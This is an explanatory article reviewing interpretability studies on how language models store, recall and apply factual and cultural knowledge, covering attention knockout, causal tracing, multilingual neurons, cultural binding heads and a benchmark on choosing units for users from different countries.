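Suppose a head is updating the word "Indian" and gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 to the earlier words "Holi", "festival" and "the". The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so most of the information comes from "Holi". Researchers can cut this link by replacing the score of 2 with minus infinity, a method called attention knockout. The weight of "Holi" becomes 0, and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. If the model's answer then changes, the link contributed to the original answer.

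In causal tracing, researchers first scramble the subject of the sentence, which makes the original answer less likely, and then restore one part of the original calculation at a time. For example, the probability of "Paris" might fall from 60% to 10% when they scramble "France", and rise to 35% when they restore one part. Restoring that part recovers half of the loss, so it probably carries information that the model needs for the answer.

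### Whether recall and guessing look different inside

Earlier studies applied these methods to correct answers and concluded that models retrieve facts in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. Saynova and colleagues suspected that models had not recalled many of those answers, so they built four separate sets of examples for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. The recall set contains correct, confident answers about well-known subjects, without any obvious cue. The heuristics set contains confident answers about invented people, which a model can't have memorised. The third set contains unconfident guesses, and the fourth contains ordinary text that doesn't call for a fact.

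In GPT-2 XL, the middle feed-forward layers had a clear effect at the end of the subject's name for the recall set, as the earlier studies had found. No single position was decisive for the heuristics set. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by about 80% for recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for ordinary text. It made little difference for heuristics, perhaps because some answers in that set depend on the wording of the question rather than on the name.

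When Saynova and colleagues mixed equal shares of answers from recall, heuristics and guesses, causal tracing produced much the same pattern as for recall alone. Researchers who average over a model's correct answers could therefore conclude that it recalls facts even if only a third of those answers came from recall.

A small network trained on the tracing results identified which of the four sets an example came from with 72–78% accuracy, where chance is 25%. In principle, a similar tool could check whether a model's correct answer about Chinese wedding dresses came from recall. But the recall set has only well-known subjects and the heuristics set only invented ones, so the network may partly have learned to detect familiar names. Detecting familiar names would not help with cultural questions, because the word "China" appears often in every model's training data, whether or not the model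 has learned anything about Chinese weddings.

### One fact in several languages

A multilingual model could store a fact once for all its languages or separately for each. In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) investigated this in multilingual BERT, using mLAMA. For each fact the model got right in several languages, they identified the 50 neurons whose values differed most from their average for that type of fact. With "William Pitt the Younger used to work in [MASK]", the active neurons were similar in English and German, as they were in Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs differed from each other. The model seems to have stored at least two versions of this fact.

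The average overlap between two languages was 0.24, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. This corresponds to sharing about 19 of the 50 neurons in each set. Whether two languages shared neurons depended more on the fact than on how closely related the languages were.

Similar neurons in two languages could mean that the model learned the fact from text in both, or that it learned it in one and transferred it to the other. To separate these cases, Zhao and colleagues searched each language's Wikipedia, which the model was trained on, for passages containing both the subject and the answer. In languages such as Afrikaans and Albanian, the model got some facts right without any such passage. Many of these were easy to guess, such as that Sega owns Sega Sports R&D or that Go Hyeon-jeong's native language is Korean, but others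 were not, such as that the programme *Crime & Punishment* first aired on NBC. Zhao and colleagues conclude that transfer happens but is limited.

Even this may overstate transfer. The search looked for exact names, so it could miss a fact in a language such as Slovenian, where names change their endings. Some of the remaining answers may also be lucky guesses, since NBC is a likely answer for any American programme.

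The same study shows how a model can score low on facts it has stored. Multilingual BERT scored 1.3% in Japanese and 12.1% in Afrikaans, although its training text included far more Japanese. On questions with one-token answers, it scored 15.3% in Japanese and 17.0% in Afrikaans. Most Japanese answers consist of several tokens, and the model had to predict all of them correctly without a candidate list. One-token answers may also be more familiar, but the very low overall score in Japanese probably reflects how the model splits words more than what it has learned.

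### Recognising a name and producing it

A model can also store a fact that it almost never produces. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares the knowledge encoded in a model's parameters with the knowledge in its output and finds more in the parameters, though the size of the gap varies. In an extreme case, a model "perfectly knows" an answer but is very unlikely to generate it even once in repeated attempts.

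*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* tests for such a gap in mythology. It covers 27 roles, such as the sun god, in each of ten traditions. The researchers gave 18 models sentences such as "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god" and trained a simple classifier to identify the tradition from each model's internal representation of the name. They also asked the models to name the figure for a given role and tradition, first from a list of the ten traditions' figures for that role and then without options. The table shows the results for four models and the average of all 18.

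| Model | Classifier identifies the tradition | Model chooses the right name | Model produces the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 74% | 25% |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 86% | 31% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 88% | 95% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69% | 95% | 43% |
| Average of 18 | 79% | 67% | 26% |

The paper concludes that the models represent the differences between traditions but lose them when they generate an answer. Other explanations are possible, because the three tasks require different knowledge. The classifier has to identify the tradition from a name, and a system that used only the letters in the names was right 60% of the time. In the multiple-choice test, a model can pick the name that sounds Finnish without knowing the figure's role. To produce the name, it has to know which Finnish figure has that role. Some of the drop from 67% to 26% may therefore come from missing knowledge.

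The wrong answers fit this explanation. When a model failed with all five wordings of a question, its answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. If the model had stored the right name but kept giving a more famous one, such as Zeus, its errors should have been more consistent. Some right answers were probably marked wrong. For example, the gold answer for the Norse sky god is Thor, although the paper notes that the chief sky god of that tradition is Odin.

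*Entangled in Representations* (2025) instead measures how far models' representations merge less-documented cultures with dominant ones. It finds less merging for the cultures with the least text, apparently because the models store little about them, in which case better prompts can't bring out the missing knowledge.

### Disabling neurons and attention heads

In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues used BLEnD to find neurons that contribute to answers about culture. Disabling these neurons, which make up less than 1% of the total, made the models much worse on cultural benchmarks but hardly affected their results on general ones. Some of these neurons mattered for all cultures and others mainly for one. The result doesn't show that the neurons store knowledge of customs, because disabling neurons that help a model process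 country names could have a similar effect.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky et al., 2025) found that models have cultural knowledge that often doesn't appear in their answers without specific prompting. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) looked for a mechanism that could explain this. It used questions that require a decision, such as which of two equally experienced presenters a festival should choose for a talk on feng shui. The options are a Chinese person, a Caucasian American, and "Either could be chosen", and the benchmark that supplied the questions counts the Chinese person as the right answer.

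To measure the effect of the cultural link, they made 847 pairs of prompts about 66 items. One prompt in each pair includes the group associated with the item, such as an Indian person for the Holi festival. The other replaces that group with an unrelated one. For each prompt, they calculated:

S = log [P(either) ÷ (P(first person) + P(second person))]

A lower S means the model is more inclined to choose one of the people. The difference in S between the two prompts measures how much the presence of the associated group affects the decision. Floro and Benedetto then repeated this comparison with a direct question: "Which of the following cultural identities is most associated with the Holi festival?"

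In each of four chat models, the study identified two or three attention heads whose links between the group and the item best distinguished the two prompts. It then cut the links from the associated group to the item in those heads. The last two columns of the table show how much this weakened the associated group's effect.

| Model | Picks the associated group when asked directly | Picks it when making a decision | Effect of knockout on direct question | Effect of knockout on decision |
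|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 27% | −27% | −24% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89% | 26% | −5% | −13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 61% | −31% | −16% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 93% | 71% | −12% | −12% |

The heads contribute to the decision. Cutting the same links in random heads from the same layers changed the effect by about 1% at most in a typical trial, and cutting the links from the unrelated group slightly strengthened it. The same heads mattered in the versions of these models without chat training, so the mechanism probably develops during pretraining.

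Floro and Benedetto conclude that the models have the knowledge but have difficulty routing it to the decision. The first two columns support the claim that the models have the association, but the knockout results don't separate having knowledge from routing it. If the heads only routed knowledge, disabling them should have affected the decision and left performance on the direct question mostly intact. This happened to some extent in Gemma, but in the other three models performance on the direct question fell at least as much as on the decision.

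The paper also reports that the models "know 3–6× more than they act upon". This is a ratio of changes in S, not of numbers of facts. For Mistral Nemo the ratio is 5, although the model picked the associated group only 1.3 times as often when asked directly.

A model that answers "Either could be chosen" may also be applying a rule that a presenter's ethnicity shouldn't matter, which many people would endorse. Floro and Benedetto leave open whether choosing by ethnicity is desirable. The direct question asks only which group goes with which item, so a model that merely associates "Indian" with "Holi" would pass. The 84–93% scores therefore don't establish that the models know what Holi is.

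Moderately strengthening the links, instead of cutting them, made the models choose the associated group 1 to 3 percentage points more often. Strengthening them further also made the models start choosing between groups on neutral topics such as cryptocurrency trading. The heads are therefore only part of the mechanism, and adjusting them is not yet a practical way to improve a model's answers.

### Using the right units in a conversation

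Units of measurement are a simpler test of whether a model applies what it knows, because most countries have an official standard. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) introduces CAPRI, a set of 4,992 short conversations between a chatbot and users from ten countries. Each conversation ends with a question about an image, such as "What is the temperature of the thermometer?" In 3,672 of them, the answer requires a currency or a unit of temperature, distance, speed or area. The model gives a number and a unit, and only the unit is scored.

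Miao and colleagues wrote each conversation in six versions:

1. the final question alone;
2. a conversation without cultural cues;
3. a conversation that stops after one cue, such as a French phone number or a mention of the French shop Fnac;
4. a conversation that stops after two cues;
5. the full conversation with both cues;
6. the conversation without cues, plus the statement "I am from France".

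The models tested were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They were also asked separately which country the user was from.

With one cue, the models identified the country about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. When the user named the country, the gap narrowed for every model except Llama, so most models could connect a country with its units. They often failed to do so when they had to work out the country first.

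The template benchmarks GeoMLAMA and BLEnD put the country's name in the question, as the easiest version of CAPRI does. A model can therefore do well on questions about what people in France do and still give a French user a temperature in Fahrenheit. Ordinary conversations may be harder still, because they usually lack CAPRI's instruction to suit the answer to the user's cultural background.

Unit scores also need a suitable baseline. The published counts and each country's conventions imply that a system that always used metric units and US dollars would be right in about 74% of the conversations. The models scored only about 30–60% without cues, so their default units must have been less consistent. Prices are the most revealing part of the test because each of the ten countries has its own currency. Without cues, Gemini gave every price in dollars.

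The defaults were not consistently American, however. When asked for the user's country without any cues, the models mostly answered "unknown" and otherwise named the United States most often, but they still preferred metric units. A model can therefore guess that a user is from one country while using the conventions of another.

People who had lived in the relevant countries used the expected units in 91% of the conversations, which suggests that the cues were clear enough. This figure is probably somewhat high, because Miao and colleagues excluded annotators whose answers were mostly wrong. The required format also prevented the models from giving both Celsius and Fahrenheit, which is often the most sensible reply when the user's country is uncertain.

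The models did much better when they could reason before answering, and best when the prompt told them to work out the user's background first. With that instruction, they chose units about as accurately as they identified the country, or more accurately. Larger models benefited more than smaller ones. The improvement is good evidence that the models already had much of the knowledge they needed, since the instruction didn't tell them which country uses which unit.

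The language of the conversation also helped, but only partly. In a small test with prices, Miao and colleagues translated conversations into Korean, French and Portuguese. Qwen3-VL 32B then had little trouble identifying the country, but it still gave 29% of prices in dollars when it saw only the final question and 5% when it saw the full conversation with cues.

It is harder to say what a well-adapted answer about customs would be. A user with a Chinese name who asks about wedding dresses may want a red one, a white one or both, and a chatbot that assumed red would be stereotyping. Miao and colleagues chose units partly to avoid this problem.

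The tests also included expressions with no single right answer, such as whether 6 p.m. is "afternoon" or "evening". The models' answers varied more between countries when there were more cultural cues, but the models did not always adapt to the culture the cues pointed to. In one set of clock images, adding a single cue made Gemini change an answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries.
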